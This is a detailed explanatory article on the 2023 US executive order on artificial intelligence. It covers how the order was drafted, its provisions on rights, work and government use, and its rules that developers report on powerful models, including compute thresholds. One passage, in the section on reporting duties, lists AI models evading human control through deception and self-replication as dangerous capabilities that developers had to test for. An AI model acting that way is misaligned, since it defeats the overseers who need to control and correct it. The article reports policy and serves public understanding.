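# Executive Order 14110: how the 2023 US order on artificial intelligence was drafted, signed and received

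## How the White House drafted and signed the order

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI), titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". He gave federal agencies many tasks, on subjects ranging from biological weapons to bias in rental housing. He also required the companies building the most powerful AI models to tell the government about them and share safety test results. Boak and O'Brien reported in *Biden signing new AI order* (2023), an Associated Press story, that agencies had between 90 days and a year to finish their tasks, with the earliest deadlines on safety and security. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

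### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide from Congress's research service, that the power is nonetheless widely accepted as part of the office. An order has legal force only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on authority that Congress has delegated.

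Most of Order 14110 met this condition easily, because Biden was instructing his own subordinates. But the reporting duty fell on private companies, so for that part he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Judges decide whether a president may act using a test from a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Under that test, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. By invoking the Act, Biden was claiming that he had Congress's authorization and therefore the stronger legal position.

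An executive order also cannot appropriate money. Biden chose to encourage, rather than command, the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the White House. A company that objected to the order could not have sued over the president's signature under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, though Richards notes that litigants may use the act against an agency that carries out an order. The plainest weakness is that any later president can revoke an executive order by issuing another.

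Draft executive orders usually follow a process set out in an order that President Kennedy issued in 1962. The draft goes first to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that clears executive orders, with an explanation of its purpose and how it relates to existing law. OMB sends it to interested agencies, which comment on policy and law and often argue over exact wording. Three rounds of drafts and comments are common. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then reviews the text for "form and legality", and staff at the Federal Register, the government's official journal, check it for clerical errors. Finally, the White House staff secretary makes sure that the relevant offices around the president agree, and sends the president the draft with the lawyers' certification and a memo on any remaining disagreements.

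None of this is enforceable, and Richards points out that presidents have issued significant orders without following it, so the procedure shows only how Order 14110 would ordinarily have been handled. Citing a scholar's interviews with former officials, Richards also reports that some orders start with an agency that wants a policy it cannot impose on other agencies, while others, like Order 14110, start with a request from the president. According to the same interviews, presidents are usually not directly involved in drafting. Biden's aides have said that he was, and most of what the public knows about the drafting comes from them.

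### From a laptop in the Oval Office to a draft

Biden inherited two executive orders on AI from Trump's first term, one from February 2019 on American leadership in the technology and one from December 2020 on its trustworthy use by the federal government. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting people from harmful automated systems. The Blueprint had no legal force, so civil rights groups later campaigned to make it binding.

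The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes text on request, and AI became a common topic of conversation. *Navigating the AI Landscape*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's recap of federal steps before Order 14110, lists an executive order on racial equity that Biden signed in February 2023. That order included provisions to keep agencies' automated systems within the law and to involve civil rights offices in decisions about them. Congress had passed no general law regulating AI and was still in the early stages of debating one when Biden signed Order 14110.

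Accounts of the order's origin tend to start with a demonstration. Levy's (2024) WIRED profile, *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, opens in March 2023, when Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, carried a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what the new technology could do. Landers and Barr's (2023) ABC News report, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, cites a White House official who said a ChatGPT demonstration took place in April. There may have been two sessions, or one that people remembered differently. Levy's dates are also a little imprecise, since the profile puts the order six months after the March demonstration, but it was signed at the end of October, seven months later.

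The accounts agree better on what Biden saw. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that the president looked at fake images of himself and his dog, read some bad machine-written poetry, and heard voice cloning software, which can fabricate a whole conversation from only three seconds of a person's speech. By their account, this led Biden to give priority to labeling and watermarking audio, images and text so that people can tell a machine made them. He also worried that fraudsters would call older Americans using a relative's voice. His speech at the signing supports this account. He talked about the three-second recording at some length, then turned to the labeling standards that the Commerce Department would help develop.

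Contacts with the companies became formal in the spring, when Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House on May 4. According to Crowell & Moring, the administration announced that month that several developers would submit their models to a public assessment against the Blueprint and the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards.

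The larger step came on July 21, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made what the White House called voluntary commitments, which included testing new models before release. A photograph in Good Morning America's *Biden executive order imposes new rules* shows Biden in the Roosevelt Room that day with leaders of five of the companies. Alabama Public Radio's *Biden's legacy on AI policy* (2024), an NPR broadcast, also mentions promises to work against discrimination and to add watermarks. More companies joined in September, bringing the total to 15. No regulator could enforce the commitments. Also on July 21, the White House said it was developing an executive order. Its fact sheet for the signing, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), presented the order as building on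 the work behind the commitments.

The pace picked up over the summer, at least in public. CSET's *Summer of AI Action*, a timeline from a Georgetown University research center, lists the August 9 launch of a government prize competition for AI tools that find and repair software flaws, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. Prabhakar indicated the same month that the White House was speeding up its work on executive action. The president's council of science advisers and the Cabinet each devoted two meetings to AI. At a Cabinet meeting shortly before the signing, apparently in October, Biden urged department heads to work together on recommendations. Landers and Barr report that Commerce and Homeland Security led the work on those concerning national security.

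Biden held the final review with his aides in the Oval Office on Thursday, October 26. The meeting was scheduled for half an hour but lasted 70 minutes. That same week there was a mass shooting in Maine, a war between Israel and Hamas, and a new Speaker of the House, so the time he spent on the order is some evidence of how much the subject mattered to him.

Accounts differ on how fast Biden told his staff to work. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." A White House official told ABC News that Biden had instructed his advisers to take the time they needed. These accounts could both be true at different moments, but the timing fits Zients's better. Biden signed the order 101 days after the July announcement, which is quick for a document that gave work to so many departments.

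### Who did the work

Reed, a long-serving Democratic policy adviser and not a technologist, led the effort. He reported to Zients, who passed on the president's demand for urgency. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reports that after the signing Reed convened the White House AI Council, a group of senior officials that the order created to coordinate its implementation. The evidence for the months before the signing is mostly what Reed and his colleagues told journalists.

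Prabhakar supplied the technical explanation, as the laptop story suggests. Ben Buchanan advised the White House on AI full time. He had joined the administration in early 2021 from CSET, the Georgetown center, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cites that move in a wider argument about outside influence on the order. Jake Sullivan was national security adviser, and Lael Brainard directed the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy for the president. Gina Raimondo was secretary of commerce. Her department had perhaps the most at stake, since it included NIST and would receive the developers' reports under the order.

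Given their responsibilities, Sullivan's staff would look first at weapons, cyberattacks and foreign rivals, and Brainard's at jobs, competition and the cost of slowing a growing industry. Wider politics were similarly split. In a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), Politico interpreted the order's scale as an attempt to hide tension between rival factions on AI in Washington, some of them powerful inside the Democratic Party. That is a reporter's inference, and the order may have grown simply because drafts tend to get longer as each interested department reviews them. But Boak and O'Brien do describe labor and civil rights groups, allies of the president, pushing the White House to deal with the harms AI was already doing.

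The White House consulted widely. Harris held roundtables with civil rights leaders and with labor leaders. In June, Biden met civil society advocates at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco and told them, "Take as long as you need." He questioned technology executives at several gatherings. He also heard from a Nobel Prize-winning physicist about how AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and from another scientist who used it to model extreme floods, which past records now predict poorly because the climate is changing.

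Some people the White House heard from wanted firmer limits on the government itself. ReNika Moore, who directed the racial justice program of the American Civil Liberties Union, said the group had met officials to press for holding "the tech industry and tech billionaires accountable". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who had helped write the administration's principles on AI, said that one of the hardest questions inside government was how to handle law enforcement's use of the technology, including facial recognition at the border. Such meetings show only that a group had access, and tracing a clause to a particular visitor would require the drafts and the comments on them.

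The same caution applies to the best-known outside adviser, former President Barack Obama. Four days after the signing, NBC News and other news organizations reported that he had been helping for months, and his office and Biden's confirmed it to the Washington Examiner (*Barack Obama has been working for months*, 2023). According to the Examiner, Obama noticed the advances in AI in 2022 and raised them with Biden, who encouraged him to consult with the administration. The two spoke by phone in June 2023 and met for lunch later that month. At Biden's request, Obama then joined conversations with Zients, Reed and Sullivan. He also talked to company leaders, advocates and academics, and discussed with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, how Congress should approach AI.

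Landers and Barr and the Examiner describe Obama as an adviser and go-between, and do not describe him writing any of the text. The ABC News headline used the word "draft" for his part in the order, and Zients said on the record that his advice had been "critical". Much of the detail comes from Obama's aides, who had good reason to present his role generously. Obama had been interested in AI since at least 2016, when his White House published a report on its future.

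### The leaked draft and the signing

Politico obtained a draft of the order before Biden signed it. The draft was 111 pages long and dated October 23, three days before the final review in the Oval Office. In a passage quoted by Political Wire, Politico's reporters gave the same page count for the order itself, so there is no sign of a late expansion or cut, though the wording could still have changed. Boak and O'Brien write that Biden and his aides met on October 26 to review and finalize the order, but they don't identify any provision that changed as a result.

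Biden signed the order on Monday, October 30, in the East Room of the White House. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023) describes a room packed with company executives, lawmakers, Cabinet members, civil society leaders and campaigners for children's online safety. The official transcript, the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris* (2023), covers 2:45 to 3:08 p.m. Biden was late because he had been on the phone with the president of the United Auto Workers, and he spent the first part of his speech on the union's new contracts with carmakers.

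Biden claimed that the order was the most significant action any government had ever taken to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. This was somewhat exaggerated, since China already had some rules in force and the European Union was finalizing a comprehensive law after more than two years of deliberation. He also said he would use the Defense Production Act to make companies "prove that their most powerful systems are safe" before release. The order did not go that far. It required developers to report on their models and test results, but not to obtain a license before releasing a product.

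Biden acknowledged the order's limits, telling the audience that "we still need Congress to act". He thanked Schumer, who was in the room, and said he would meet Schumer's bipartisan group of senators the next day. He asked for laws to restrict the personal data that technology companies collect and to ban advertising targeted at children. In a statement the same day, Obama asked Congress to fund the work.

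The date of the signing suited the administration's diplomacy and may have been chosen partly for that reason. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was hosting the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, and Harris was due to leave for it the day after the signing. She told the East Room audience that the administration intended its domestic actions to "serve as a model for international action". The order gave her a finished national policy to present at the summit. The G7 group of large democracies had also released a code of conduct for AI developers that week. In London on November 1, Harris announced a United States AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department would set up within NIST to evaluate advanced models. The order itself did not create the institute, but the institute would do much of the testing work that the order assigned to NIST.

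### When the internal papers can become public

The order, the fact sheets and the transcript are public, and they establish what Biden signed, when, and how he explained it. Accounts of the spring demonstration, the length of the last meeting and Obama's part rely on interviews. Many of these date from the week of the signing, several of the speakers were anonymous, and all of them had an interest in portraying Biden as curious and in command. One official told ABC News that Biden had been involved "at every turn", a claim that could be checked if the working papers were released.

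Those papers belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, and the National Archives already has custody of them. The Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives January 20, 2030 as the date from which anyone may request them under the Freedom of Information Act, though archivists may open some sooner. Many of the most useful ones could take longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026), a president may close certain categories of record for up to twelve years after leaving office. Those categories include confidential advice between a president and his advisers, which fairly describes drafts and comments on an executive order. If Biden used that power, such papers could stay closed until January 2037, and either he or the sitting president could still claim privilege after that.

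On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the entire Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. Judge John Bates ruled in May that the White House must keep complying with the act, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports. The administration appealed, and NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers* (2026) previewed the hearing on October 16. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*, the appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer hard on where a president's authority over his papers would end. The case is about Trump's records, but a ruling that the entire act is invalid could also put the 2030 date for Biden's records in doubt.

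Researchers can also seek drafts and comments from the files of the Commerce Department or Homeland Security. These are agency records, which fall under a separate law, and anyone can request them now. Agencies may withhold internal deliberations, so the released documents are likely to be heavily redacted.

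## How the order was organized, and its provisions on rights, work, competition and government use

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and has thirteen sections. After a short statement of purpose, section 2 set out eight principles. AI had to be safe and secure, and the government would promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, guard privacy, manage its own use of AI and lead abroad. Biden told agencies to follow these principles "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Section 3 defined terms. Sections 4 to 11 each gave directives for one principle, in the same order. Section 12 created the White House AI Council, and section 13 limited the order's legal effect.

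Counts of the order's directives differ. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford HAI, a university institute that built a public tracker of the order, gives 150 requirements. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions. Both found that the order assigned work to more than 50 federal bodies. The totals probably differ because 42 of Stanford's requirements had no deadline, which leaves 108 that did, and Harris and Jaikaran's tables concentrate on tasks with a due date.

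By Stanford's count, offices within the Executive Office of the President led 25 of the tasks and the Commerce Department led 24. About two thirds of the requirements were in the sections on safety, innovation and government use. Nearly all the deadlines fell within a year, and almost a fifth within 90 days. A few were outside the range that reporters gave at the signing. The secretary of transportation had a task due in 30 days, while the National Science Foundation had 540 days to set up four research institutes. The deadline for the institutes would have fallen in April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order. Stanford HAI suggested in November 2023 that the White House might be hurrying because a later president could revoke the order, though it noted that agencies had already begun much of the work.

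### How a directive worked

One directive in section 6 shows the usual structure. Biden gave the secretary of labor 180 days, until April 27, 2024, to publish principles and best practices that employers could use to reduce AI's harms to workers and increase its benefits. She had to consult other agencies and outside groups, including unions and workers, but could choose which ones. The principles and practices had to cover at least job losses and career opportunities, labor standards and job quality, and employers' collection of data about their staff.

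The order required one Cabinet member to produce the principles, but employers had no duty to adopt them. Once the principles were published, the heads of other agencies had to consider encouraging their use in government programs.

In the order, "shall" required an official to do a task as far as the law and available money allowed, while "shall consider" required the official only to examine an option. The secretary of state, for example, had 120 days to consider starting a rulemaking about which exchange visitors must return home for two years, and a reasoned decision against it would have satisfied the order. Outsiders have trouble checking whether an official has considered something. Stanford's researchers had found that agencies carried out requirements with deadlines in earlier AI orders at a considerably higher rate than those without, or at least that the public could confirm it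 more often.

The phrase "is encouraged to" created no duty. Biden used it mainly for the independent regulatory agencies, which section 3 left out of the definition of "agency". In a single sentence on tenant screening, he directed the housing secretary to issue guidance but only encouraged the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to do the same. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the order instructs the Federal Trade Commission to use its rulemaking power, but in the official text Biden only encouraged the commission to consider whether to use it.

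Section 13 stated that the order gave no one a right to enforce it in court against the government. Pressure to finish the work therefore had to come mostly from the White House, through the White House AI Council, which Reed chaired. The order named 28 other members, from the secretary of state to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Reed could invite the heads of independent regulators. The council was meant to coordinate and had no power to overrule a department, and section 13 preserved the authority each department already had by law.

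### Civil rights

Williams (2023) sorted the order's directives by type in *What Does Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Actually Say?* and showed that much of the order consisted of instructions to write guidance. Section 7, on equity and civil rights, consisted largely of such instructions.

Section 7 began with criminal justice. The attorney general had to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights laws against discrimination involving AI, and the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had 90 days to convene the leaders of federal civil rights offices. Within a year, the attorney general also had to report to the president on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic analysis. The report had to identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate, and recommend safeguards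 and "appropriate use limits", but the section itself did not ban any of these uses.

The order's provisions on public benefits covered software that states and localities use to run federal programs. The secretary of health and human services had 180 days to publish a plan to promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The secretary of agriculture had the same time to issue guidance for that department's benefit programs. The guidance had to help officials audit the logic behind individual decisions and check whether the systems produced fair results overall.

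The order gave the secretary of labor a year to publish guidance on how federal contractors could avoid discrimination when they used AI in hiring. It gave the housing secretary 180 days to issue guidance on how screening tenants by their criminal, eviction or credit records could break the Fair Housing Act and other laws. The guidance also had to cover advertisements for housing and credit that online platforms target by algorithm. Biden encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring the companies they oversee to test their lending models and automated home appraisals for bias.

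None of this changed what counted as discrimination. A landlord who rejected tenants with a biased screening tool broke the same law before and after the order. Guidance could still affect what landlords and software vendors did, since they would know how the department interpreted the law.

### Work and competition

Besides the principles for employers, section 6 required two reports within 180 days. The chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers had to report on AI's effects on the labor market. The secretary of labor had to assess how well agencies could support workers who lost their jobs to AI. That assessment had to cover programs such as unemployment insurance and job training, as well as possible new legislation.

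The secretary of labor also had to issue guidance making clear that employers who use AI to monitor or assist employees' work must still pay for all hours worked, as the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires. The worry was presumably that software would count only the minutes when a worker appears active. Biden set no deadline for this guidance. By Stanford's count, only half of the requirements concerning workers had deadlines, compared with 90 percent of those concerning safety.

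Biden told every agency head developing AI policies or regulations to use existing powers, as appropriate, to promote competition. That included addressing concentrated control of key inputs, which section 2 listed as semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage and data. The Federal Trade Commission was arguably the body best placed to act against a dominant AI company, but he could only encourage it to act.

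Biden had more control over money that Congress had already provided. When spending funds from the CHIPS Act of 2022, a law to support American chipmaking, the secretary of commerce had to help startups and small firms compete. The methods included mentorship, more access to data and equipment, and a flexible membership structure for a new national semiconductor center. The Small Business Administration had to prioritize AI training and assistance when awarding up to $2 million in prize money.

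### Immigration, research, consumers, privacy and work abroad

Section 5 also required the State Department and Homeland Security to speed up visas for AI experts and review the ways they could stay in the country. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a program to give researchers access to computing power, data and models.

In section 8, Biden encouraged independent regulators to use their full range of powers to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and other AI risks. He gave firmer instructions on health, transportation and education, including a program to track clinical errors caused by AI. On privacy, OMB had to examine how agencies buy and use personal information from data brokers, and NIST had to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a dataset reveals about any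 one person. Abroad, the secretary of state was to encourage allies to support commitments like those American companies had made in July, while the Commerce Department planned international work on technical standards.

### The government as a user of AI

Most of section 10 depended on guidance that OMB had 150 days to issue. The guidance had to require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, with primary responsibility for coordinating the agency's use of AI, encouraging innovation and managing risks. It also had to set minimum practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety, and list uses that agencies should presume have such effects. OMB's director would chair a council, separate from Reed's, to coordinate agencies' own use of AI.

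Biden wanted agencies to use more AI and to use it carefully. He discouraged them from broadly banning generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Agencies were to restrict particular services based on risk assessments, and to give staff secure tools for experiments and low-risk routine tasks.

Stanford counted 21 requirements on hiring AI experts into government, 14 percent of the order's total and more than on any other subject. White House officials had 45 days to convene a task force, and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had to consider faster hiring powers and run a joint recruitment for several agencies. Stanford HAI attributed the long list partly to confusing federal hiring rules. Hiring was also urgent because agencies needed experts to carry out many of the order's other tasks, often within a few months. Government Executive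 (2024) reported that by September 2024 OMB officials had told congressional auditors of more than 150 hires into AI and related roles.

### The dispute over the Blueprint

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Blueprint was voluntary, so civil rights and technology groups saw the planned order as a chance to give it legal force.

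On August 3 the Center for American Progress (2023) and eight other organizations, including the NAACP and Public Citizen, wrote to Biden and Harris. They asked for an order that would bind all federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients to the Blueprint. They argued that the government should not use an AI system unless someone had shown it to be effective, safe and nondiscriminatory. They added that the government is the country's largest employer and one of the largest buyers of technology, so its requirements would influence what companies built for everyone else. Covering grant recipients would extend the requirements to local police departments that buy AI systems with federal money.

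The groups wanted implementation plans within 90 days, full compliance within a year, and a coordinating body such as a White House council on AI. They warned that the guidance OMB was already preparing on agencies' use of AI would not be enough on its own, and neither would compliance with NIST's risk management framework, a voluntary method for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

More than 60 organizations repeated the request on September 5, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023). Their letter, posted by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2023), asked that law enforcement and the national security community not be exempt. A group of Democratic lawmakers wrote in support on October 11, in a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2023).

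The main opponent was the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. It told Axios that binding requirements would be too burdensome, and hard to enforce without instructions on how to implement them. Its *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023) added that the administration had called the Blueprint a white paper and not government policy. The Chamber suspected that agencies might already be using it in purchasing decisions, and requested records from OSTP and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal buying.

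The Chamber was right about the Blueprint's status, and companies could fairly complain if a document they had been told was voluntary became a condition of government contracts. Its argument about competitiveness was weaker, at least as stated. The groups asked for rules on what the government used and funded, so a company with no federal money or customers would have had no direct duty under them. The Chamber also claimed that OSTP had not involved enough outside groups. The August letter described a year of consultation that included industry, but neither account was detailed enough to settle the point.

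### How far the order and the OMB draft went

Biden cited the Blueprint in section 2 as an earlier step to build on, and in section 10 as a source for the minimum practices that OMB would require of agencies. Those practices were to include, "where appropriate", public consultation, checks on data quality, action against discrimination, notice that AI was in use, continuous monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. Biden did not make the Blueprint itself binding, so parts of it would bind agencies only through OMB's guidance, which the groups had called insufficient on its own.

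OMB released a draft of that guidance on November 1, two days after the signing, according to EPIC's *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Use of AI in Government*. A Federal Register notice from the Office of Management and Budget (2023) then invited public comment. The draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was much more specific than the order. Agencies would have until August 1, 2024 to apply the minimum practices to any AI that affected rights or safety, or stop using it.

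The draft had two long lists of uses that agencies had to presume were covered. The safety list included systems that control or strongly influence dams, power grids, voting infrastructure and the movement of vehicles. The rights list included facial matching by police, asylum decisions, detection of student cheating, tenant screening, hiring, medical diagnosis and eligibility for benefits.

Before using such a system, an agency would have to write an assessment of its purpose, risks and data, test it in realistic conditions, and have someone who had not helped develop it review it. The agency would then have to monitor the system and have a person review it at least once a year. Where rights were at stake, the agency would also have to test for disparities between demographic groups and consult the people affected. It would have to tell individuals when AI had meaningfully influenced a decision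 against them, where practicable, and offer a way to appeal to a person. If the agency could not adequately reduce a harmful disparity, it should not use the system.

A chief AI officer could exempt a listed use from the required practices by determining, after a documented risk assessment, that it did not affect rights or safety. The officer could also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to report either decision to OMB within 30 days, but did not need OMB's permission. This put a lot of trust in an official whose duties also included promoting AI within the agency.

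The groups got some of what they had requested. They got a White House council, though their letter may not have been the cause. The draft covered federal law enforcement, and its August deadline for high-risk uses was earlier than the one-year limit they had proposed. It also applied to independent regulatory agencies, which most of the order did not bind. But it excluded AI in national security systems, for which Biden had ordered a separate memorandum, and it exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

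POLITICO's *Biden to push for government standards on AI* reported earlier in October that the White House planned to use federal purchasing power to shape standards across the industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint, told the reporters that companies would "have to adapt accordingly" if the order covered purchasing and grants. The purchasing section of OMB's draft guidance contained only recommendations, such as getting proper documentation from vendors and checking their claims, but the draft still put indirect pressure on vendors. An agency could not keep using a high-risk product that failed the minimum practices, so a company that refused to supply information about its data or testing might lose the agency's business. OMB also had 180 days after issuing the guidance to develop a way to bring AI contracts into line with it.

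Grant recipients received the least attention, and neither the order nor the draft memorandum generally required them to follow the Blueprint. The closest Biden came was the guidance for states running federal benefit programs. A city police department that bought facial recognition software with a federal grant, for example, would not have had to follow the minimum practices. OMB issued the final memorandum on March 28, 2024, the last of the 150 days Biden had allowed.

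## The safety and security provisions, and the dispute over who shaped them

Section 4, the longest part of the order, contained the duties that Biden placed on private companies. Subsection 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to report on future large models.

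### What developers had to report

The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output), and worked in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

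The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model with such a dangerous ability met the definition even if the developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using it.

Developers had to report which models they were training or planning to train, and how they protected that work from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held each model's weights, which are the parameters it has learned, and how they guarded the weights. A thief who copied them would have the finished model without paying to train it. Developers also had to report the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws, and what they had done to meet safety objectives.

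NIST had 270 days to write guidance for those tests, so the first reports were due six months before the guidance was. In the meantime, developers had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Subsection 4.2 did not itself order companies to run such tests or let the government block a release, whatever the results.

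### The thresholds

A model's ability to design a pathogen is hard to predict before it is trained, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. The Commerce Department was to define which models and computing clusters the reporting rules covered, and could update the definition. Until it first did so, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialized model could be dangerous at a much smaller size.

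A common approximation shows what the general threshold meant in practice:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. For each token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This estimate applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the reporting threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^26, and its developer would have had to report it, although it would probably be only a little more capable.

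The order also covered any cluster of machines in a single data center, linked by fast networking, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that maximum would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training is slower, and at 40 percent of the maximum it would take about 29 days. *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would have needed roughly 50,000 H100s to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

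No publicly known model had crossed the general threshold of 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first to pass even a tenth of it, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model estimated to exceed the threshold. xAI released it in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order, so public estimates suggest that no company released a model above the threshold while the order was in force. The rules could still have applied to some companies, because they covered planned training and computing clusters, and xAI must have done much of its work on Grok-3 before the revocation.

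In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed a later xAI model, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, though many developers do not publish their figures. In 2025 Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator who kept the reporting threshold at 10^26 would soon be collecting reports on many models well behind the best ones.

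The order's computing threshold reappeared after the order ended, in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same wording Biden used. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the California total includes computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model, a point the order left open. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law separately defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and applies its compliance duties mainly to them. The European Union set a lower threshold, 10^25, above which it presumes that models pose "systemic risks".

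### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Biden based the reporting rules on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president gather information from companies. Within weeks, Morrison Foerster asked whether that power covered these disclosures. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, called the use of the act an overreach. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, compared subsection 4.2 with the act's definition of national defense and said the order was driven by broader worries, including discrimination and lost jobs. The objection was that Congress wanted the government to be able to get what it needs for defense, and that safety tests on a commercial chatbot have little to do with that.

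Biden's lawyers seem to have expected this. The subsection tied the reports to "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The act's stated purposes include maintaining and enhancing the domestic industrial base. Nicastro (2024) told a House panel that Congress had broadened the act's definition of national defense over the years, and with it the purposes for which presidents may use the act. The Institute for Law & AI's legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* listed the act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing advanced AI, but said a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

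The point about discrimination and jobs does little to weaken subsection 4.2, since its reports were about weapons, cyberattacks and stolen models. It was less clear whether a power to collect information for the act's purposes could support open-ended reporting by companies with no defense contract. No court appears to have ruled on that question before Trump revoked the order.

The precedent came up again in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that Biden's order made it harder for the company to claim that the act did not cover AI at all. But Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, the act's main power to compel companies, and Biden's use of the information power did not settle how far Title I extends. Trump's 2026 order on AI avoided the problem by making cooperation voluntary. Under it, companies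 can give the government access to advanced models for 30 days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*.

### Cloud customers, standards, biology and content

A foreign company can train a model on American chips by renting them from a cloud provider instead of buying them. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resell American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, verify their customers' identities, and keep records of payment methods and internet addresses. For these rules he relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.

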